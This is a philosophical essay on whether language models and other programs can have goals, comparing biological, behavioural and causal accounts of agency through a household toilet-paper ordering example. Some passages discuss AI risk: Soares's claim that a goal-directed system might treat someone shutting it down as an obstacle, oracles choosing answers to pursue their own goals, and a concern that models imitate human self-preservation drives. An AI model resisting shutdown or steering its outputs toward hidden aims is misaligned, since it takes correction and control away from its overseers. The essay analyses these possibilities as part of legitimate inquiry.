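Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that such a model is a "library-that-talks". The people who wrote its training text had purposes, and traces of those purposes remain in the text, so the model's output has the structure of purposeful writing without a purpose behind it. Similarly, a recorded speech can be persuasive although the loudspeaker has no opinions. Barandiaran and Almendros use "operation" for what a machine does, "action" for what a person does, and "task" for anything that could be either, so ordering twelve rolls is a task that the model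 carries out as an operation. They don't mean this as a dismissal, and they also object to calling language models "stochastic parrots", a popular label for programs that string words together by probability, partly because real parrots are agents and partly because the models can do so much that parrots can't.

Barandiaran and Almendros give a model a larger role when it works closely with a person. A notebook stores what its owner has already thought, but an autocomplete system that draws on a writer's earlier documents can suggest the end of a sentence before the writer has thought of it, and the writer may accept it as exactly what they meant. They call the result "midtended" agency, because the intention forms partly in the writer and partly in the exchange with the machine. They think no earlier tool has been so closely involved in forming intentions. So even on a strict view of who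 can have goals, a program on a server can help shape a goal, provided that a living person adopts it.

They leave open whether a genuinely digital form of agency might still emerge. They also suggest its absence might be intended as a safety feature, since a system that can create its own norms can also reject the ones people give it.

### Goals from outside

Much of Jaeger's case rests on the claim that an algorithm's goals come from outside it. But organisms didn't choose their goals either. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* traces those goals to natural selection, with lifetime reproductive success as the highest goal, and points out that a simple organism doesn't choose its purpose. The same passage gives the temperature that someone programs into a thermostat as a familiar example of a goal.

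Defenders can reply that natural selection isn't an agent and has no purposes, so nobody imposed anything on the bacterium. It's hard to see why this matters. Suppose chemists assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule, identical to a natural one, because they wanted it to eat spilled sugar. It would rebuild itself, swim towards the sugar and starve without it. Although its makers designed it for their own purpose, Jaeger would have to say that it had goals of its own, since it would have the same organisation as any other bacterium and he looks to biological laboratories for artificial agents.

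A better reply is that selection doesn't guide a bacterium while it swims, as McShea stresses. Its present structure does, wherever that structure came from. But the same is true of a language model in use. The training objective stops operating when training ends, and the model then runs on the structure training left in it. If present structure is what counts, critics have to find the defect there and not in the model's history.

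*Defining Agency* allows that an agent's goals can come from outside it. A child learns from other people that stealing is wrong, and the norm becomes the child's own if the child takes it in, acts on it, and is in some way better or worse off for keeping or breaking it. On this account, a language model fails only the last of these conditions.

Philosophers also distinguish between how someone came to desire a thing and whether they desire it for its own sake. A woman whose parents raised her to love music may now love it for no further reason. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* examines the four main philosophical views of these intrinsic desires and argues that, on the whole, the views give good reasons to think realistic AI systems can have such desires. The claim covers only desires in a minimal sense, without consciousness or emotions.

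McShea and Babcock go further and say that guidance always comes from outside the thing it guides. A dung beetle, for example, uses the Milky Way to roll its ball in a straight line. To explain what is special about agents, *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) distinguishes being goal-directed from being self-directed. In their account, how much agency a system has depends on how many guiding structures are inside it and how deeply they are nested. This turns a yes-or-no question into one about how much of what steers a language model is in the prompt and how much is in the model. Experiments on models' goals can help answer that question, though none could show that a goal had come from nowhere.

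### Staying alive and other goals

The remaining argument is that a program has nothing at stake. A norm is something that a system can fail to meet. The failure is the system's own problem, and not just a disappointment to its owner, only if it makes some difference to the system. An organism that keeps failing eventually dies, but failure leaves a program unchanged.

Critics can object that staying alive is only one goal among many. Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, call survival just a difficult, long-term goal. McShea and Babcock make the related objection that theories based on self-maintenance suit a body that holds its temperature steady, but an embryo and a person with a plan are both becoming something new. Jaeger admits that some animals sacrifice themselves, and explains most cases by the benefit to their relatives. That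 explains how the behaviour evolved, but a bee that dies from stinging is still not maintaining itself.

Barandiaran and Almendros answer that people maintain more than their bodies, because each person is also a web of habits that keeps itself going. Someone who thinks of themselves as a philosopher wants to write a good paper, and writing it helps them go on being a philosopher. This account covers many more goals, but it makes computers harder to exclude. If a web of habits can count as a self that needs maintaining, critics will ask whether a program that keeps notes on its own methods, relies on them and acts to preserve them can count too. The 2009 definition doesn't rule such a program out in principle, but the program's processes would have to really sustain one another and run down if separated.

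Suppose the ordering system must now pay for its own server out of the money it saves the household on toilet paper, and another program deletes it if the account is empty. It would then have something to lose, and good orders would help it continue. It still wouldn't meet the 2009 conditions, because technicians replace the disks and the power company supplies the electricity whatever the model writes. If it did meet them, it would have a new reason to keep money in the account, but the explanation of why it orders twelve rolls and not 1,200 would be much the same. Self-maintenance here looks like an additional goal, not the source of the goals the system already had.

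A defender of this view would say that the deletion rule is artificial, because an organism decays without anyone making a rule. Jaeger notes that an algorithm does no work to persist and that people can store, erase and reload it as often as they like. Being storable is a poor test, because clinics freeze human embryos for years and thaw them without harm. Work is a better test, since a living cell must constantly spend energy to remain a cell, while none of a language model's computation goes into holding the model together.

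That difference is real, but whether it matters depends on what a goal is. If having a goal means caring about the outcome, it is plausible that only something fragile can have one. If it means selecting outputs that bring about one outcome rather than another, fragility seems to add nothing. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* makes the weaker, more defensible claim that being able to maintain its own existence makes something "at least a candidate" for goal-directedness. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* proposes a different basis, in which engineers build a system that regulates itself, keeps its goals coherent under disturbance and revises them when necessary. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* goes furthest and treats circuits as simple as a thermostat's as the smallest examples of goals.

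### Simulated storms

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. He thought that a program that simulates understanding likewise doesn't understand. Jaeger takes a similar view of agency. He accepts that programs can imitate self-producing systems, as researchers have known since John von Neumann's work on cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules), but he thinks they only mimic what organisms do.

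Some simulations produce the real thing. A simulated pocket calculator gives real sums, because a sum only has to be correct, and a program that simulates a chess player plays real chess. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, because that takes water.

The comparison with a simulated storm clearly fails for effects once a system has an output channel. If somebody connects the simulated storm to a sprinkler, people get wet. Likewise, the order for twelve rolls is real, and so is the household's loss of money. The comparison also fails when a system chooses an output by its expected effect. A navigation program that compares how two routes would change the traffic has actually compared them, just as the calculator has actually added.

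The storm comparison doesn't show whether having goals is like being wet, which a simulation can't bring about, or like adding, which it can. Jaeger's account gives a reason to group it with being wet. If having goals means producing one's own parts, then a simulated cell has none, because the computer keeps running even when the cell starves on the screen. Someone who doesn't already accept that account has no reason to be persuaded by the comparison. It also fits language models poorly, because they don't simulate organisms but produce text, which is as real as text written by a person.

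### Whether a model's states can be about the world

A goal has to be about something. If nothing inside a language model is about toilet paper, the model can't have the goal of getting any. Philosophers call the question of how a symbol is connected to the thing it stands for the grounding problem. Searle's best-known example is the Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling the characters and produces sensible replies without understanding them. Barandiaran and Almendros doubt that we can trust our intuitions about the room at the scale of a modern model. They estimate that a person working forty hours a week would need about 500 million years to do the arithmetic that GPT-3, a model from 2020, needs to summarise one essay.

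Jaeger argues that "the algorithm's model of the world is its world". Training may place "rain" close to "umbrella", but he thinks this only relates symbols to other symbols, and that the algorithm can never reach anything beyond symbols.

Part of this argument is too strong. People also learn about most things at second hand. Barandiaran and Almendros, setting out a view they later reject, explain that someone who reads in a weather app that it will rain makes the same inference about taking an umbrella as someone who looks out of the window. Jaeger also writes that a purely formal system has no double meanings, and that an algorithm never has to work out what is relevant. Yet language models explain jokes, which usually depend on both. The fixed format of the input doesn't determine what the model should do. The instruction "Keep the household supplied" reaches the model as a few numbered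 tokens, but it doesn't specify whether to buy extra before guests arrive.

But a model's correct use of the word "rain" doesn't prove that any state inside it is about rain. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give the example of throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment, an observer might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Similarly, researchers can often decode information from a model's internal activity even though the model doesn't use it. To find out whether the model uses it, they have to change that activity and see whether the output changes. Even if it does, this shows only that the state affects the output, not what the state refers to.

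Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière try to answer this in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They draw on theories that explain what a state is about partly by its history. On these theories, a state in an animal's brain can be about food because it carries information about food and selection preserved it for that reason. Mollo and Millière argue that training can play the same role as selection. If people reward a model for true answers, training preserves internal states because they fit the world, and not only other text. They conclude that a system needs neither a body nor senses for its states to refer to things, and that having them wouldn't be enough.

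Jaeger can't easily dismiss this argument, because he also relies on evolution to explain how a bacterium distinguishes food from poison. The argument is weaker for training on text alone, and Mollo and Millière claim less about it. Such training rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the sentence is true, so if thousands of pages repeat the same mistake about the weather, the model learns the mistake.

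In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, David Chalmers defends the more general claim that there could be a pure thinker, a being that can think without ever having sensed anything. If he is right, a lack of senses doesn't show that a system can't think. A pure thinker could think about mathematics most easily. Thinking about toilet paper would be much harder, because something has to connect the thought to the paper. A language model has an indirect connection, through the people who have bought toilet paper and written about it.

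A scaffold makes the tie more direct. Ma and Narayanan distinguish embodiment, or presence in physical space, from grounding, which gives symbols consistent meanings based on things outside them. They argue that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. In their account, intelligence consists of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. Prediction doesn't need grounding, and a system can ground the other three in a digital environment that responds to what it does. The household's system fits this description well, because the stock figure in its input comes from a count of real rolls.

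Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model on a server that stores its memories in files, writes its own tools and has one human helper who does only what it asks. The helper gives it the goal of earning a certain amount of money by a deadline. The model sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each line of work earns, and shifts its effort accordingly. None of this requires a body. Ma and Narayanan still expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems that have one, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build.

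The example is a good reply to Jaeger's claim that an algorithm can't get beyond its own symbols, since the algorithm here gets feedback from customers on whether its programs are worth paying for. It doesn't answer his claim about wanting, because Ma and Narayanan assume that energy and computing power cost the agent almost nothing, which removes the pressure to survive that he considers essential. They also say that an "uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent as long as it achieved its goals effectively.

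## The view that a goal is a pattern in what a system does

On this view, having a goal only means steering towards one outcome rather than others, so a system can have goals without being alive or having anything to lose. Whether a program on a server wants something is then a question about its behaviour, which people who hold this view would answer by putting an obstacle in the program's way and watching what it does next.

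### Correcting errors

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, credits it with leading Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to shrink the gap between how things are and a target.

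Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, ignore an object's internal structure and look only at its inputs and outputs. They call its behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition. A clock doesn't, although its maker had a purpose, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. A gun doesn't either, since someone can fire it at random.

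Suppose the torpedo is 10 degrees off course and corrects its heading at each step by k times the error:

next error = (1 − k) × current error

If a torpedo corrects half of its heading error each time, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then 2.5. If it corrects by 2.5 times the error, the error goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5, and the torpedo swings more and more widely and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare such swings to those of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When these patients lift a glass of water to drink, their hand shakes more and more as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. They are clearly trying to drink, so a system can have a purpose and still fail badly at it. The evidence for the purpose is that the system's corrections depend on the error.

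An obvious weakness of the definition is the phrase "may be interpreted", which its authors admit is vague. With enough imagination, an observer can interpret almost anything as directed at a goal.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the observer's interpretation central but tried to show that it was not a matter of taste. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as its designer intended, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire in its situation, and predict that it will do what serves those desires.

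The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict a chess program. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, and an opponent who assumes that the program wants to win can ignore the rest. Dennett also makes a much stronger claim, that having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail.

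Critics objected that, on this view, everything would have beliefs and desires. A lectern, for example, could be said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there, since it does stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern wouldn't move, so attributing this desire to it doesn't help us predict anything new, whereas we can predict more about the chess program by assuming that it wants to win.

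Another worry is that goals would then depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, and who would not need to ascribe desires to us, just as an engineer doesn't need to ascribe them to a thermostat. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians foresee each movement of the broker's fingers, but countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Someone who sees only particles doesn't see what these alternatives have in common. Similarly, the household's ordering system could ask for "12" rolls or "a dozen", or place two orders of six. Someone with a complete record of the server's transistors could predict which, but anyone who knows that the system is trying to keep the cupboard full can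 predict that about twelve rolls will arrive.

Dennett thinks we choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. Two rival interpretations of the same person may work equally well, and he thinks that in such a case there is no further fact about which is correct.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter standard in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He says that an explanation by goals should unite behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal finds food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and these may share no physical feature that sets them apart from its other behaviour. One mechanism explains every case in which a simple thermostat turns on the heating, so talk of its desires unites nothing that the mechanism doesn't already explain. By this standard, a language model that books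 a flight by website, email or telephone is a better candidate for having a goal than a thermostat.

Dennett also thinks a thermostat has beliefs only in a very thin sense. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to heat. He imagines giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The more he adds, the fewer other jobs the device could do without a redesign, and the more definitely its internal states are about the temperature of one particular room. His account therefore constrains what is inside a system, because only something with a complicated internal organisation could behave so appropriately in so many situations.

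### Steering past obstacles

Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in a similar sense when they warn about AI. In *Learning to Want*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, they say an AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, by reliably steering towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. They leave open whether it has anything like human feelings.

Their examples in *The Road to Wanting*, on the same site, show that such steering comes in degrees. A rolling rock gets stuck in the first ravine it meets. If an object kept changing course to avoid ravines until it reached the foot of the mountain, we might start to say it wanted to get lower. A thermostat steers a little. It can keep a house between 70°F and 74°F in most weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely.

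Digger wasps are sometimes more flexible. A wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, and the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares find this second wasp's behaviour more purposeful because she dropped a routine that wasn't working.

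They also warn against confusing a device's goal with its maker's. The engineers who built IBM's chess computer Deep Blue wanted to beat Garry Kasparov and become famous. Deep Blue steered the game toward a win, but it would be a mistake to say that it wanted its engineers to be famous.

Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that AI systems will behave more as if they want things as they get better at long tasks. A large engineering project runs into unforeseen obstacles. A system that turns to something else at each obstacle won't finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to its target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

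Soares acknowledges that this definition makes the link between long tasks and wanting close to a tautology. He also claims that the target need not be the one people trained the system to pursue. This second claim is not a tautology, and he says he gives even less argument for it. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want food, warmth and admiration, and they invented birth control. A system with an unintended target might treat someone trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

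Commenters on the post objected that a system could complete long tasks with only short-term wants. Suppose a model works on a six-month project, and a person rates each hour's work by how much it seems to help. The project may succeed even if the model only ever aims for a good rating for the current hour. Commenters also pointed out that people who can change what a system pursues by changing its prompt have little reason to fear that it will resist. Defenders of the post replied that a system still has wants even if people can see and change them.

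I think both sides are right about the household's ordering system. Over a year, it keeps the cupboard stocked despite late deliveries and changing prices, so by Soares's definition it wants the cupboard full. But the model inside it handles each day's text separately, and the standing instruction keeps the target the same from day to day. If the household replaces that instruction with "stop ordering", the system no longer wants the cupboard full the next morning. Persistence over a year therefore doesn't show that the model has a year-long aim, or that the system would resist a change of instruction. Even strong persistence can be narrow, since a chess program may win from almost any position but do nothing when its opponent tips over the board.

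A later reviewer of Soares's post, on the same page, points out that language models don't pursue long-term goals on their own, which investors complain about and people worried about safety find a relief. The reviewer doesn't think this shows that disaster is likely, because a system could also want to act with integrity, and that want could win when it conflicts with a long-term goal.

### The mouse on the ice

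Someone watching a system might not see it meet any obstacles, and might have to guess what it would have done. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn that question into an experiment. Miehling and colleagues adopted their causal definition, which says that an agent would adapt its policy (the rule for what it does in each situation) if its actions influenced the world differently.

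A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can set off left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse sets off to the right, it gets the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

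P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

P(cheese | left) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

So the mouse should go right. The difference between the two probabilities simplifies to (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and going right is better whenever this is positive. Here it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The experimenters then move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time. Setting a quantity from outside is called an intervention, and this one is written do(q = 0.1). The difference becomes −0.4, and a mouse that learns of the change over repeated trials will start going left. The experimenters could instead put the cheese back and make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only a quarter of the time. The difference is again −0.4, so the mouse should set off to the left in order to slide to the right. A mouse that heads for the side where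 it usually smells cheese would pass the test with the moved cheese but fail the one with the slippery ice.

The method of Kenton and colleagues also tests whether the mouse responds because of the consequences of its choice. If the experimenters carry the mouse to a random square whichever way it sets off, its choice no longer affects anything, so an agent has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves. If the mouse still changes direction, something other than the consequences is causing the change.

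Similar experiments can separate what the mouse values for its own sake from what it values as a means. If the cheese arrives at random wherever the mouse is standing, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system under assumptions that include every agent always making its best choice and knowing about the interventions. Real animals and programs often don't meet these assumptions. A negative result also proves little if the change was too small. With q = 0.6, the difference is still positive, at 0.1, so even a perfectly rational mouse would keep going right.

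### Thermostats and trained programs

If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room gets cold, making the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, it is not an agent by the causal definition. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent.

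Kenton and colleagues reach the same result for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries outputs and learns which ones bring higher numerical rewards. After training, developers usually freeze the policy, so the program's experiences no longer change it. If someone then reverses a game's controls, a typical frozen program will keep pressing the buttons that used to work. Training would have found a different policy for the new controls, so the agent is the program and its training together. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

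This partly supports the everyday belief that a machine's goals belong to the people who made it. If only the combination of thermostat and designer adapts, it's reasonable to look for the goal in the designer. That reasoning doesn't apply to a machine that can make the adjustment itself, so whether it applies to language models depends on whether they can do this.

### Adapting within one conversation

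Most chatbots also run with frozen weights, which means the numbers that training adjusts no longer change. But Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell people in words that their actions now have different consequences, and the same is true of language models. Suppose the household adds a line to its instructions: "The supplier now sells in packs of six, and the quantity is the number of packs." A competent model will then write "2" instead of "12", changing its output to get the same result without further training.

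Whether this counts as adapting depends on what we mean by the policy. If we mean how the model responds to stock figures for the rest of this conversation, the policy has changed. I think this is the better description, because a person who hears about the packs of six adapts in the same sense. If we mean a fixed rule from every possible text to a next token, the policy hasn't changed, because the rule always gave "2" for texts containing that line. But a person could also be described as a fixed rule, from everything that has ever happened to them to what they do next, and then nobody would ever adapt to anything. Kenton and colleagues say only that frozen policies "in general" won't be agents, which leaves room for exceptions such as a model that adapts within a conversation.

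One such success isn't enough, because the model might just be following a familiar convention about packs. A harder test would change the supplier's system, without telling the model, so that each unit ordered is a pack of six. The model orders 12, and the next day's stock count has risen by 72. If it works out what happened and writes "2" next time, it has responded to the effects of its output. The household could also tell the model that the ordering tool is disconnected and that nothing it writes will reach the supplier. If it still converts rolls into packs, the conversion isn't evidence that it is trying to fill the cupboard, just as people's habits don't show what they are trying to achieve.

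This kind of adaptation may also be brief. If the scaffold starts each day with the original instructions and without yesterday's results, the model will write "12" again and another 72 rolls will arrive. By the causal definition, the model may then be an agent for the length of a conversation, and how much it keeps of what it learned depends on the household and the scaffold.

### Whether agency depends on a frame

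The thermostat is an agent only if we include its designer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on such choices, which they collectively call a reference frame. They draw four conditions from the 2009 definition of agency and argue that each requires a decision that the system itself doesn't settle.

One choice is where to draw the boundary, and another is which variables to put into the causal model. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method finds an agent with some sets of variables but not with others. Jonathan Richens is an author of both papers.

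An observer also has to decide which goals count as meaningful. One can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour have the same problem. A reward of zero for every outcome makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits anything a system might do. The observer also has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation, and this choice can matter a lot, as the two descriptions of the ordering model's policy show.

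Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but that doesn't mean anyone may say anything about what is an agent. Velocity also depends on a choice, the frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the ground. Neither number is the real one, but once we choose a frame, the answer isn't a matter of opinion. We can also convert one number into the other by a rule, and in both frames the passenger is getting closer to the front of the train.

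The choice of boundary works much like this. "The thermostat doesn't adapt" and "the thermostat and its designer adapt" are both true. Likewise, a company that says its model isn't an agent and a critic who says that the model with its tools and instructions is an agent may both be right. But the comparison isn't perfect, because nobody has found a general rule for converting a verdict in one frame into a verdict in another. Abel and colleagues present a purely philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof to future work.

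Deciding which goals are meaningful is like deciding who is tall. People can disagree about the cutoff while agreeing on everyone's height. Similarly, they can disagree about what goals the rock and the model have while agreeing that the rock won't grow to fit a wider pipe, and on whether the model writes "2" after the change to packs of six. Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict and explain. This would rule out the rock's wish to convince everyone, which predicts nothing we didn't already know. Some disagreements would remain, because people want to predict different things.

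Claims about agency can be meaningful even though they depend on a frame, but this dependence makes "Is this AI an agent?" an incomplete question. To answer it usefully, we have to specify which system we mean and what change that system would adapt to.

### What Dung and Butlin add

Some philosophers accept that patterns of behaviour matter but think there is more to agency. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung accepts Dennett's account as the minimum. On his account, a system has goals in this minimal sense if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs it. A pocket calculator doesn't have goals in this sense, because it doesn't seek out or maintain any state. A chess program does, and so does a sufficiently complex language model, whose behaviour Dung thinks we can best predict by assuming that its goal is to predict text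 accurately. That assumption suits a model trained only to predict text better than one that developers have trained further to carry out requests, because the request is then usually a better guide to what the model will write.

Dung doesn't think that this settles how much of an agent something is, and grades systems on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What raises a system's score |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Pursuing certain states, and choosing actions by the value of their expected outcomes |
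| Autonomy | Starting its own activity, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help |
| Planning | Learning that some outcomes are useful for later ones, and planning further ahead |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them |

A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, scores low on efficacy and high on the other dimensions. A language model without tools lacks efficacy, and it lacks autonomy because it waits for a prompt. A scaffold can raise both scores without changing the model's goals or reasons. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, also recommends treating agency as a set of dimensions instead of looking for one correct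 definition.

Even the dimension of goal-directedness, at its higher levels, requires more than a pattern in what a system does. Dung distinguishes habitual control, in which a system has learned which actions tend to work, from goal-directed control, in which it represents how good an outcome would be and how likely each action is to produce it. Psychologists tell the two apart by devaluing an outcome. They might train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unpleasant to it somewhere else, and see whether it still presses the lever. A rat that presses out of habit keeps pressing for a while. The household could run a similar test by mentioning that everyone is about to move out, without saying anything about orders.

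None of the five dimensions requires a living body, and none requires consciousness by definition. Dung leaves consciousness out partly because it is hard to study, and considers it an open question whether a system could score high on all five without being conscious. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a single internal requirement, that an agent can model what would happen if it acted in different ways. The thermostat fails this test too, because only its designer had such a model.

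In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that having a goal requires a particular kind of history of learning or selection. His example of something without goals is AlexNet, a program that learned to label pictures. During training, it labelled each picture and was then given the correct label. Its answer didn't affect which picture came next, so it never had to learn to produce one output for the sake of a later one.

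His contrasting example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. For each situation s and action a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a player can pick up a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or open a door that scores nothing but leads to a treasure worth 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and, for simplicity, the program corrects the whole error each time. After the program first takes the treasure, its estimate for that action is 10. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for opening the door becomes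 9, while picking up the coin is worth only 1. The program has learned to open the door because of what comes later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and thinks it is why systems trained by reinforcement learning count as agents.

Language models can learn both from existing text and from the results of their own actions. When a model trains on existing text, the text determines the next token whatever the model predicts, so its outputs don't affect its later inputs. By Butlin's criterion, this training gives it no goals. If developers then let the model carry out whole tasks with tools and reward it for finishing them, each tool request affects what it sees next, and training can reinforce the earlier steps that led to success. This looks like the learning history that Butlin requires for goals.

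Relying on history is a problem because different histories can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a company trains one model by rewarding it for completed tasks, then trains another to copy the first model's outputs, token by token, until nobody can tell them apart. Butlin's criterion seems to imply that only the original has goals. That is hard to accept if we talk about goals to predict what a system will do, because the copy would get around any obstacle that the original would. It is easier to accept if we talk about goals to explain where the behaviour came from, since only the original learned to take each step because of what it would lead to.

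## The view that a system can understand the world and want nothing

By Butlin's criterion, a model that has only learned to predict existing text has no goals, however much it knows. Some researchers hope to build a system that understands the world and wants nothing from it. They think this is possible because knowing what will happen is separate from preferring one outcome to another. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, compare such a system to the laws of physics. Gravity holds the planets in orbit and pulls apples to the ground regardless of who is affected.

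A system could plausibly have knowledge without preferences. McShea describes a purely logical being that knows what a bear will do and doesn't mind, and a taxi with a perfect map can't choose a turn without a destination. The dispute is mostly about engineering. Training might give a system preferences that nobody intended, and a system without preferences might be too slow or too ignorant for anyone to choose it.

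### Tools, oracles and characters

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. He called such a program a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would carry out the best option itself.

A tool in this sense ranks routes by how long they take, but it doesn't choose what to display based on how the driver will respond. Suppose a driver always takes the route that the program advises against. The tool would still recommend the fastest route, but a program that wanted the driver to arrive early would recommend the slowest, so that the driver would take the fastest.

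In the same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Confinement limits what a system can do but doesn't change its goals, so an oracle with goals could choose its answers to achieve them.

Others have argued that language models already lack goals of their own. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared a language model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things that happen under those laws. On this view, a model continuing a story about a thief can write out the thief's plans without sharing the thief's desire for the jewels. Murray Shanahan and colleagues made a similar case in 2023 with the game of twenty questions. A model says it has thought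 of an object and answers questions about it. If the user regenerates the last answer, in which the model names the object, it may name a different one that also fits the earlier answers. A person would normally have picked an object at the start, but the model had not committed to one.

This is a good reason not to assume that a model has its character's goals. It doesn't make the output any safer, since a model playing a thief can send a real fraudulent email if it has an email account. Researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, see the imitation itself as a danger because a model trained to continue human text may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

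### Three pillars of agency

LawZero's researchers say that agency depends on affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness, each of which is a matter of degree. A system's affordances, the actions it can take, can be few, like those of a scale that only displays weights, or many, like those of a language model with internet access. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal.

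Fornasiere and colleagues explain this last pillar with a classifier, a program that sorts things into classes. Suppose it is sorting an email that is equally likely to be spam or not. If training scores the program only on how well its probabilities fit the data, its best answer is a 0.5 probability of spam. If the developers make spam count double, its best answer rises to about 0.67. The evidence doesn't favour spam, so the program now has a preference. By the same standard, a chess engine is goal-directed and a model of human text isn't, although a scaffold or further training can easily give the model goals.

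In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues claimed that removing any one pillar would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Fornasiere and colleagues say more cautiously that it would substantially reduce the risks. Their caution is sensible about affordances, because any system that answers questions has some, and even a one-word answer can lead someone to sell a house. LawZero limits both affordances and goal-directedness, but its case depends mainly on limiting goal-directedness.

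### Marking who said what

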